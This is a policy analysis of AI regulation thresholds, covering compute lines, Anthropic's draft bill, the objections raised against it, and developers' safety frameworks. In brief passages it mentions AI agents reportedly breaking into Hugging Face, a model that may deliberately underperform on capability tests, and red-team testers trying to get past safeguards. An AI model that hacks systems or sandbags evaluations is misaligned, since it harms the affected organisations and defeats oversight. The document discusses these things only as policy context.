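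The Center for Data Innovation groups distillation with pruning (removing parameters) and quantization (storing them less precisely), which also produce cheaper models that behave much like the original. But under SB 53, a pruned version of a frontier model would presumably remain a frontier model if the same company made it, while the count of training compute starts over for a distilled model.

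### How fast does a fixed line age?

Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold every year. The time it takes to fall tenfold is

log(10) ÷ log(3) ≈ 2.1 years

An ability that once required 10^26 FLOP would then require 10^25. By the same arithmetic, by December 2026, about 3.1 years after Biden's order, a developer could match what 10^26 FLOP could achieve when the order came out using about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold.

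Threefold turns out to be a reasonable guess. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. Their 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement about where the line should be now:

| Compute needed halves every | Fall per year | Time to fall tenfold | December 2026 equivalent of 10^26 in October 2023 |
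|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.9 years | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| **8 months (central estimate)** | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 1.4 years | 5.8 × 10^23 |

The estimate is based on how well models released between 2012 and 2023 predict text, so it leaves out most of what reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have added since. For abilities such as hacking, the true rate may well be faster than the central estimate, so the figures in the last column are probably too high.

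Chips have also been getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If the compute needed to train a model with a given ability also falls tenfold in that time, a training run that once cost $70 million would cost about $3.5 million.

The threefold yearly gain in efficiency is only an upper limit on how fast legislators might need to lower the threshold, as Heim and Koessler point out. If defenders use AI to fix software flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, a given level of hacking ability becomes less dangerous, and the threshold could stay where it is or even rise. Regulators may also learn that models they had worried about are harmless.

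### What Anthropic disclosed

Until recently, the argument that a compute threshold would miss important models rested mostly on small models and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped establish the scaling laws for language models in 2020, gave a more direct example on 4 December 2026. He stated that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP.

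When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it called the law's 10^26 training-compute threshold "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might fall below it, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn recount. Anthropic proposed a federal framework with a 10^25 threshold in June, which gives it a reason to publicise the gap. But it is also admitting that the state laws don't cover some of its own best models.

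The word "most" matters little because a developer's releases include small, cheap models that nobody would expect to exceed 10^26 FLOP. The claim about models that advanced the frontier is more important, but McCandlish did not give a compute total for any of them. A frontier model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would suggest that the 10^26 line is slightly too high. One trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would mean that even the European line was missing leading models.

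He also didn't say how Anthropic counted training compute. A model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and 7 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would be below the threshold if Anthropic counted only pretraining, but above it under SB 53, which counts both. Without knowing the method, an outsider can't tell which Claude models fall outside the state laws, or whether Anthropic's figures are comparable with another company's.

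Even if the figures follow SB 53's definition, Anthropic would still have to publish a safety framework as long as it had one model above the compute threshold. But it could legally release a leading model below the threshold without a transparency report. Anthropic publishes similar reports anyway, but another developer might not.

McCandlish also mentioned the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but that case is weaker evidence about compute. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, California said the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. That threshold depends on the incident rather than the model's compute. Under SB 53, losing control of a frontier model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that hurt nobody could go unreported however much compute the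 model had used.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that California should have kept his earlier bill, SB 1047, but that bill also used a compute threshold of 10^26. Herbosch (2026) explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable in the EU, but he warns that future incidents may not be. The incident is a good reason to reconsider which events developers must report, but it doesn't show that a lower compute threshold would have helped.

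### Protecting small models

With a compute threshold, small developers can also tell that the rule doesn't apply to them. In June 2026, Yo Shavit defended compute standards as protection for small models, while Joshua Achiam criticized them. Both have worked at OpenAI.

Shavit's defence holds up against most of the evidence against compute, because it requires only that models far below the threshold be unlikely to cause a catastrophe, not that compute rank the best models correctly. For example, a university group that trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens uses 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, more than a thousand times below the American threshold. The group can work out that it is exempt with one multiplication. Under a standard based on capabilities, it might have to test whether the model could help with hacking and biological weapons just to show that the rule didn't apply.

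This protection should last for some time. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model of that size won't match what 10^26 FLOP could achieve in October 2023 until about 2030. But a small model distilled from a leading one, meaning trained on its outputs, could reach that level much sooner. A compute threshold would exempt the maker of such a model, even if it were dangerous, just as it exempts the university group.

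People with different aims complain that compute thresholds miss dangerous models. Newsom justified his 2024 veto of a safety bill partly by arguing that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as large ones. The Center for Data Innovation shares the concern about missed models, but it also wants the regulated category to stay small and worries that the 10^26 threshold may cover a couple of hundred models by 2030. Anthropic wants a lower threshold. They can all accept that compute is a poor measure of capability and still disagree about how many companies the law should cover.

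### Possible repairs

The proposed fixes differ most in how they treat unusual models. Three hypothetical models serve as examples. The first is a new frontier model from a large laboratory, trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The second is the start-up's distilled model from the earlier example, which turned out to be very good at hacking. The third is an older model from the large laboratory, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP but now mediocre.

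| Who is covered | New frontier model (5 × 10^25) | Distilled hacking model (6 × 10^23) | Older, mediocre model (2 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^26 | No | No | Yes |
| Models above 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Models above a tenth of the largest run (here 3 × 10^27) | No | No | No |
| All models from companies that spend over $1 billion on AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Models above 10^25 that also pass a capability test | Yes | No, never tested | No, after testing |
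| Any model that passes a capability test | Yes | Yes | No, after testing |

**Lowering the threshold** is the simplest change, and US law already uses a lower one. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, a Treasury rule in force since January 2025 prohibits certain American investments in Chinese AI systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and requires investors to notify the department of others involving systems above 10^23. A 10^25 threshold for developers would probably cover most of the frontier models that McCandlish described, unless they used far less compute than 10^26. It would still miss the distilled model and would cover many more harmless ones, and regulators would need to lower it again in a few years.

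Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also worry that developers might stop training just below a compute threshold, leaving their models more error-prone. This seems unlikely while crossing the threshold mainly brings paperwork, because a leading company would lose far more in sales from a weaker model than it would spend on a transparency report. The problem would be more serious if crossing the threshold triggered restrictions.

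A threshold defined relative to the leading models would change without new legislation. Heim and Koessler describe one version, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. They also interpret the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, which refers to "the most advanced" models, as a standard that changes as those models improve.

A compute threshold tied to the largest training run would rise over time, while one meant to track a fixed level of ability would fall. Heim and Koessler reported that the compute of large training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, the relative threshold would rise 16-fold in two years. The fixed-ability threshold would fall to a ninth of its starting value over the same period, assuming efficiency tripled each year. If both started at 10^26 operations, the relative threshold would reach 1.6 × 10^27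 and the fixed-ability threshold would drop to about 1.1 × 10^25.

A rising compute threshold keeps the number of covered models small, which suits a regulator with few staff. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer because a competitor has trained a bigger one. A threshold set relative to other models is also hard to plan around, since a rival's unannounced training run could move it while a developer was still training.

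*Effective compute* is meant to correct for efficiency by measuring how much compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with older methods. A run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP using methods four times as efficient as the older ones therefore counts as 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler thought this measure was useful inside companies but advised regulators against it, because researchers had not agreed on which measure of performance to use and outsiders would need to know a good deal about a company's secret methods to check the result.

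Rules based on company spending avoid the need to judge each model. If a rule covers everything that a large laboratory releases, it doesn't matter whether one of its best models used 5 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists training with more than 10^26 FLOP as only one of several signs that a company is large enough to regulate. Others include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development and more than $500 million in yearly spending on AI research.

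Spending tests miss small companies with dangerous models, including those that distil a leading model cheaply. They can also burden a rich company whose models are all unremarkable. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* would address the second problem by adding a capability requirement. The California Legislative Analyst’s Office (2026) describes a measure of this kind, in which a new state commission would set the capability threshold.

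The federal FRONTIER Act applies its spending tests only to companies that exceed the 10^26 threshold. A laboratory that spent $10 billion on AI but kept every model below the threshold would have no obligations under any tier. McCandlish's disclosure makes such a case easier to imagine, although his company apparently still trains some models above the threshold.

Heim and Koessler recommended using compute to decide which developers must test their models' capabilities, and using the test results to decide any further duties. This would spare a mediocre older model that exceeds the compute threshold from those further duties. A distilled model below the threshold would still go untested. A regulator could narrow this gap by keeping the power to designate models below the threshold, as the European Commission can, but it would first have to notice them.

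Capability tests also have weaknesses. They can't take place before training, and failing to find a dangerous ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Companies can choose tests that suit them, and a model may deliberately underperform. The Center for Data Innovation would nevertheless define the whole category by capability, and wants Congress to direct CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to write and update the definition. Such a definition could cover the distilled model. But someone would have to test a model to find out whether the definition covers it, so the small developers Shavit wants to protect would need another exemption.

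California may soon rely less on thresholds of any kind. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California on 18 November, recommends baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Taken literally, this would cover models trained with less than 10^26 operations and remove the exemption for small developers. Legislators would probably restore some kind of size test before passing it.

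By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Heim and Koessler claimed similar advantages for compute, and capability tests do poorly on all three criteria. Even if the department decides that the 10^26 threshold misses too many leading models, it could still find that another compute threshold is the easiest replacement to justify.

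## Who would bear the cost of a lower compute line?

Large AI companies would bear nearly all the cost of Anthropic's proposed 10^25 FLOP line, at least for the next few years. The proposal covers only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Without that size test, the line would also cover smaller developers, and more of them each year as training gets cheaper. David Sacks, the proposal's best-known opponent, raises objections that are much stronger against a compute line alone than against one with a size test.

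### Why Anthropic moved from 10^26 to 10^25

Anthropic (2025) accepted the 10^26 line for the time being when it endorsed California's SB 53, and praised the bill for sparing start-ups and smaller companies, which it thought less likely to develop powerful models. Nine months later, its Advanced AI Framework proposed a line ten times lower. Anthropic (2026) based the new scope on its current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires, and expected that amount to fall. The framework would have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, and it allowed that a capability threshold might become necessary later.

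The framework would also require more of each covered company than SB 53 does, so a company between the two compute lines would go from having no duties to having heavier ones than California now imposes on anyone. In a summary of its proposals, Anthropic argued that transparency alone was no longer enough because AI was advancing so fast. Its main example was Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

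### Sacks's objections

Sacks attacked the compute line on 17 October, after the press obtained Anthropic's draft bill. He warned under the heading "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" that the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St. He returned to the subject on 30 November, just after Amodei published a letter asking Congress again for federal rules. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the letter had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

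Sacks said leading models use roughly 10^27 FLOP, so the proposed line is about a hundred times too low to mark the frontier. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* also reports his argument that smaller firms and independent developers would have to pay to comply with rules meant for more advanced systems. Better-funded laboratories could absorb the expense more easily and would gain an edge.

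The factor of a hundred may be right for the largest training runs, but developers keep their compute totals secret. It is too high for at least some leading models, since Anthropic has disclosed that several Claude models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 operations.

The two sides also disagree about what the line should mark. Sacks wants it to mark the frontier, which would make it rise over time, while Anthropic wants it set where a model could be dangerous, which would make it fall. To answer Anthropic, Sacks would need to show that models near 10^25 are harmless, which a comparison with the largest runs doesn't do.

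### Does the draft bill have a size test?

The framework explicitly includes a size test, but whether the draft bill kept it is less clear. 24/7 Wall St. reported that the draft classifies models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, and did not mention a size test. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the bill "represents the proposals outlined" in the framework, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the bill a "translation of those ideas into legislative language" in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026).

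Based on these descriptions, the draft probably has the same test, although Cimino added that it leaves out some of what Anthropic wants. If the drafters did drop the test, Sacks's warning about start-ups would fairly describe where the bill was heading.

### How many developers are between the lines?

A rough count is possible from figures for each line. The 33 models that Epoch AI found above 10^25 in June 2025 came from 12 developers, or 2.75 models each. The projections cited by Crowell & Moring for 10^26, about 30 models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, imply that the number above a line grows about 1.9-fold a year. Suppose the same rate holds for the lower line, the number of models per developer stays the same, and about five developers have passed 10^26 so far:

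| | December 2026 | December 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 | 85 | 300 |
| Developers above 10^25 | 31 | 110 |
| Developers above 10^26 | 5 | 20 |
| **Developers between the lines** | about 25 | about 90 |

The 2028 figure is probably too high, because established developers will release many of the new models. But even 90 developers worldwide would be a small part of the AI industry.

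For a fast-growing company, the choice of line mostly affects when its duties begin. The largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024. At that rate, a developer takes about 20 months to get from 10^25 to 10^26. A company that trains one model at 3 × 10^25 and goes no further would be worse off under the lower line, because it would have no duties under the higher one.

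Sacks has a better case over the longer term, because a 10^25 FLOP line with no size test and no revision would eventually reach a large share of AI start-ups. On Clark's 2024 assumptions, a run of that size cost about $10 million. If the price of computation halves every 2.1 years, it costs about $4 million now and will cost about $2 million at the end of 2028 and $600,000 at the end of 2032. By then a start-up with a modest first round of funding could cross the line.

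### What would compliance cost?

Neither Anthropic's framework nor EconoTimes' account of Sacks's remarks puts a dollar figure on compliance, so the argument about small firms rests on the list of duties. Under the framework, a covered developer would have to:

- test its models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, and write, publish and follow a safety framework
- certify every year that it has complied
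- publish a risk report every six months, and a system card for each release that is materially more capable or has materially weaker safeguards
- hire at least one qualified independent evaluator, and give it access to unredacted reports and the company's most capable models
- run a security programme against both outsiders and insiders, with regular penetration tests
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and keep an anonymous channel for staff who want to raise concerns.

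Security would probably cost the most, because the framework is meant to protect against state-backed thieves. Much of the remaining cost is staff time, which doesn't shrink in proportion to the company, since a firm with 40 employees needs a safety framework about as long as one with 4,000.

Suppose the whole package costs $5 million a year. That is a quarter of the yearly budget of a start-up that spends $20 million, but 1% of the AI revenue of a company that just passes Anthropic's test with $500 million. Sacks is right that fixed costs favour richer companies, but the framework doesn't impose them on the start-up. Even if compliance cost five times as much, the smallest company covered through its revenue would pay 5% of that revenue.

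Some safety advocates think the audits would be too cheap. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, with no licence and no set standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point" (quoted in Hashim (2026), *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). If Bullock is right, the audits would do little for safety, but they would also be a weak barrier to small competitors. Proposals that address his concern, such as licensing evaluators, would raise that barrier and worsen the problem Sacks describes.

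### Would a size test protect start-ups?

It would protect most of them, though the details matter. Anthropic's test has an *or* in it: high revenue or high spending is enough. The federal FRONTIER Act requires both revenue and spending before a developer counts as "large". Here is how each test would treat four invented companies that have trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, if the FRONTIER Act also used a 10^25 line:

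| Company | 10^25 line alone | Anthropic's test | FRONTIER Act's test for "large" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: $20 million revenue, $100 million a year on AI | Covered | Exempt | Not large |
| Laboratory with no revenue: $1.2 billion a year on AI | Covered | Covered | Not large |
| Coding company: $600 million AI revenue, $150 million a year on AI | Covered | Covered | Not large |
| Growing laboratory: $60 million revenue, $400 million a year on AI | Covered | Exempt | Large |

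The FRONTIER Act's test would burden the growing laboratory more than Anthropic's test would. The Act's lowest tier has no financial test, so with a 10^25 line all four companies would have to provide transparency and incident reports. Copying the Act's tiers would spare the small start-up the audits and the safety framework, but it wouldn't give Sacks a complete exemption for that company.

Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with US state and local governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold" of $500 million in annual revenue. Maxwell Zeff, who interviewed him, replied that Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral had each raised billions of dollars and might reach the threshold soon. These are unusual start-ups, but they could become Anthropic's competitors. Zeff thought Fernandez would do better to argue that any company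 able to build a powerful model should follow the same rules, because the risks are the same. That argument is sound, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim that start-ups have nothing to worry about.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has suggested going further and letting a company's size, such as its yearly spending on AI research or computing, trigger the rules. Anthropic's proposal is already close to this. A company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI can easily afford a $10 million training run, so the compute line would rarely decide whether it was covered. The line would matter more for which of its models need system cards, and it would also matter for large software companies that earn a lot from AI but train only modest models. As training gets cheaper, many of these companies could cross 10^25. "Most of Silicon Valley" may therefore fairly describe the established firms,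 even if start-ups stay exempt.

### Start-up investors and open-weight developers

Some investors object to the laws for reasons that have little to do with the compute threshold. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that inaction by Congress does not entitle states to "fill the gap with sweeping AI laws". They base this on the constitutional limits on state interference with interstate trade, and would leave regulation of the national AI market to Congress. Their argument applies only to state laws, whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26.

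Under Anthropic's framework, the government could in extreme cases require a developer to restrict access to a model already in use. A company that serves a model from its own computers can do that, but open-weight developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and can't get them back. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. An evaluator might therefore judge an open model more harshly than a closed one of equal ability.

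Start-ups that build on open models also need to know whether the original developer's compute counts towards their own total. In July Sacks cited Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor, which both trained the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 further on their own data. He was objecting to proposals to treat such models as tainted by intellectual property theft, which he said would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). A compute line raises a different problem if a start-up takes an open model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 10^23 of its own. Anthropic's framework doesn't settle whether the start-up has then developed a model above the line. If it has, and its AI revenue exceeds $500 million, it would owe the full set of duties for adding 0.3% to the original compute. The European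 Commission's rule would avoid this outcome, because it normally makes a modifier responsible only after it adds a third of the original compute.

Fernandez told WIRED that Anthropic had not specifically targeted open-source models in any legislation it had endorsed, and that capabilities mattered more than how a developer built the model. Many in the industry distrust the company on this. That month Nvidia organised an open letter defending open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days later, but Anthropic did not. Masnick (2026) charged in the headline of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good".

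### Is it regulatory capture?

Sacks was already making this accusation in October 2025, long before anyone proposed 10^25 in Washington. He said that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). California's line was 10^26 at the time, and its heavier duties applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Going back to 10^26 would therefore probably not satisfy him, although his October 2026 post conceded that some of the draft's ideas might suit true frontier companies.

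Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who disclosed the Claude figures in December, said that the lower line might burden his company more than it would most other developers. He thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so more of its models would fall between the two lines (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He acknowledged that Anthropic can't see its rivals' training data.

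Even if he is right about the models, this is a weak reply to Sacks, because the capture argument is about who can best afford the rules and who has to change their practices. Suppose Anthropic has ten models between the two compute lines and a smaller rival has two. Anthropic would have to publish more system cards, but it already publishes them, along with a safety framework, so its extra cost might be close to zero. The rival might have to hire its first compliance team. Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did, and would stop competition from pushing developers to cut back on safety. A company would support such a law whether it sincerely wanted safer AI or wanted its rivals to share its costs.

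The size test is better evidence against capture. A company trying to hold back small competitors would be unlikely to exempt every developer below $500 million in AI revenue and $1 billion in research spending. One could still suspect that the rules would slow the few well-funded laboratories just behind the leaders, and the three companies Zeff named are the ones to watch for evidence of that.

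Safety groups also see self-interest in the draft, but they think Anthropic is asking for too little regulation of itself. Hashim thinks Anthropic is protecting itself from the government, since the proposal would make a dangerous model hard to block. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, complained that the draft would override state laws without creating a federal regime "that can evolve in time". Their criticism is hard to reconcile with Sacks's view that Anthropic is trying to overload the industry with rules. Both views could be partly right if Anthropic is proposing duties it finds easy and legal protections it finds useful.

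### Europe's experience with 10^25

The EU has applied duties at 10^25 FLOP since August 2025, with no revenue test, so its law is closer to the one Sacks fears than Anthropic's proposal is. Epoch's count of 12 developers is the best guide to how many companies were above the line when it took effect. The Act exempts open-source models from some of its paperwork, but not if they count as posing systemic risk.

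In July 2025 the head of Mistral, France's leading model developer, joined more than 40 other European executives in calling for a two-year pause in the EU AI Act's main obligations. The Commission refused, and Mistral signed the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models that same month. Meta, then the best-known American open-weight developer, would not sign, citing legal uncertainty. Mistral's decision to sign suggests that it considered the duties bearable, though it may also have wanted good relations with regulators.

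There is little evidence yet of what compliance has cost, partly because enforcement began only in August 2026. An American developer that sells a model above 10^25 FLOP in Europe must already evaluate it, secure it and report serious incidents there. A US line at the same level would mostly add the independent evaluator and the six-monthly risk reports for that developer. Developers that stay out of the European market would bear the full cost.

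Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would prefer to discipline AI companies through product liability, and notes that Europe's strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Liability requires no safety framework or audit, so a start-up whose products hurt nobody might pay only for insurance. But liability normally has no compute or revenue threshold, so a small company that sold a harmful product could face a ruinous claim even if it were too small to be covered by Anthropic's proposal.

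## What capabilities should trigger a restriction, and how are they tested?

The leading AI developers worry about much the same capabilities: helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out serious cyberattacks, and automating AI research. They differ more in what they promise to do once a model has one of these capabilities. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development at the highest level of danger. Google DeepMind's mostly calls for better security and safeguards, and Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026. No test settles whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds, so the companies rely on expert judgement, mostly that of their own staff.

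### If-then commitments

A company safety framework is mostly a set of conditional promises. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer commits to having a specific safeguard in place before releasing it, or in some cases before training it further. People who disagree about how soon models will become dangerous can accept the same promise, because it requires little of the developer until a model reaches the threshold.

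Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. It defined capability levels and the safeguards each would need. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI. OpenAI published one that December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with a version covering autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA.

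A few days later, at the AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies adopted the structure as a common commitment. Each agreed to publish the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate precautions, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary and let each company choose its own thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has since compared the policies of a dozen companies and found conditions for halting development in eight of them (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*).

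### The current thresholds

The table summarizes version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July; version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025); and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April.

| Threat | Developer and level | What the model can do | What the developer will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological or chemical weapons** | Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon and use it | Maintain its "ASL-3" protections or better ones |
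| | Anthropic, novel weapons | Replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend those protections to more uses; advise policymakers on the most worrying threats |
| | OpenAI, High | Give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| | OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a threat with laboratory tools and no human help | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
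| | Google DeepMind, critical level | Assist with an attack enough to raise the risk of severe harm | Secure the weights; add safeguards before outside release |
| **Cyberattack** | Anthropic | No threshold | No set response |
| | OpenAI, High | Automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | As for biology, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour in large-scale internal use |
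| | OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| | Google DeepMind, critical level | Assist with an attack enough to raise the risk of severe harm | As for biology |
| **Automated AI research** | Anthropic | Replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Security research, monitoring of all critical internal development, alignment tests, published risk reports |
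| | OpenAI, High | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Strong security |
| | OpenAI, Critical | Fully automate AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| | Google DeepMind, critical level | Speed up AI research enough to reduce society's ability to manage AI risks | Secure the weights; add safeguards before outside release and high-risk internal use |

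Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include filters that block dangerous requests, access controls, payments to people who report jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic also publishes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, such as security that could stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, but it doesn't promise to follow them unilaterally.

These thresholds concern very large harms. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold covers events at least as bad as COVID-19. The draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in October sets its threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries, so a government could have grounds to act on a model that OpenAI's framework would not restrict.

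A policy with a lower threshold can still have a weaker response. If AI systems doubled the pace of progress, they would cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research but not OpenAI's test of speed, which requires a fivefold increase. However, Anthropic's planned response to crossing its threshold is mostly better monitoring, security and reporting, while OpenAI's is a halt. Google DeepMind's framework allows further development at a critical level if the company judges its security adequate. It requires safeguards against misuse only for outside release, so the company could keep using a model internally without them.

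### How the promises have changed

Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was well below the thresholds or already had the required safeguards. The new version commits Anthropic only to what it plans to do regardless of its rivals, and separately sets out what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that the total risk depends on every developer. It said that if it stopped to add safeguards while others kept going, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models.

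Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving a model that crosses the threshold for automated research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a convincing case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Neither covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation that motivated the change. If Anthropic went ahead in such a race because its rivals posed similar risks anyway, it would have to explain the comparison publicly. Its board and the trust that elects most of the board would also have to approve the decision if the comparison played a major part in it.

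The argument is reasonable if the rival would continue regardless. But each developer judges that for itself, so two companies that would both rather stop could each keep going because they expect the other to. A common limit for the industry is one way to avoid this.

OpenAI's framework also has a clause about rivals, with tighter conditions. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind has more discretion, because it may consider whether equally capable models with few safeguards are already public when deciding if a release's risk is acceptable.

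The companies have made smaller changes in both directions:

| Change | Effect | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: the ability to replicate autonomously prompts more testing, no longer automatic safeguards | Weaker | At the levels first chosen, the ability didn't call for stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic, October 2024: new threshold for AI research | Stricter | Rapid progress could outrun the company's ability to assess risks |
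| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion leaves the framework | Weaker | The risk didn't fit the definition of severe harm; usage rules would cover it |
| Anthropic, May 2025: ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Weaker | The main biological threat was a jailbreak that many people could use, not theft by a few employees |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026: new, lower "tracked" levels for some risks | Stricter | To deal with significant risks before they become severe |
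| Anthropic, July 2026: narrower threshold for automated research | Weaker | AI that only offsets a slowdown doesn't show that progress will accelerate |

Google DeepMind also raised its security standard for misuse risks in April, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

Anthropic's July change can affect whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose that AI normally advances by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in compute each year, as in Anthropic's own illustration, where doubling the pace means an 81-fold increase. Suppose also that progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI help, but AI systems doing research bring it back up to ninefold. Two years of threefold progress make ninefold, so the AI has doubled the pace compared with progress without it. Under the July wording,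 the model hasn't crossed the threshold, because the overall trend hasn't changed. Someone who wanted to know how much of the research AI was doing would probably say that it had.

### Risk tiers in Europe

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI limits how vague a framework can be. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. For each systemic risk, signatories must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that their model hasn't reached. They must also state their *acceptance criteria*, the conditions under which they would consider the risk acceptable, and leave a margin for error.

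A tier describes how dangerous the model would be without safeguards, and an acceptance criterion describes how good the safeguards have to be. For example, a developer's second cyber tier might cover models that can attack ordinary company networks. The developer might accept the risk of such a model only if expert testers fail to get past its safeguards in 200 hours of trying. If the testers succeed after 50 hours, the developer has to improve the safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, and then assess it again.

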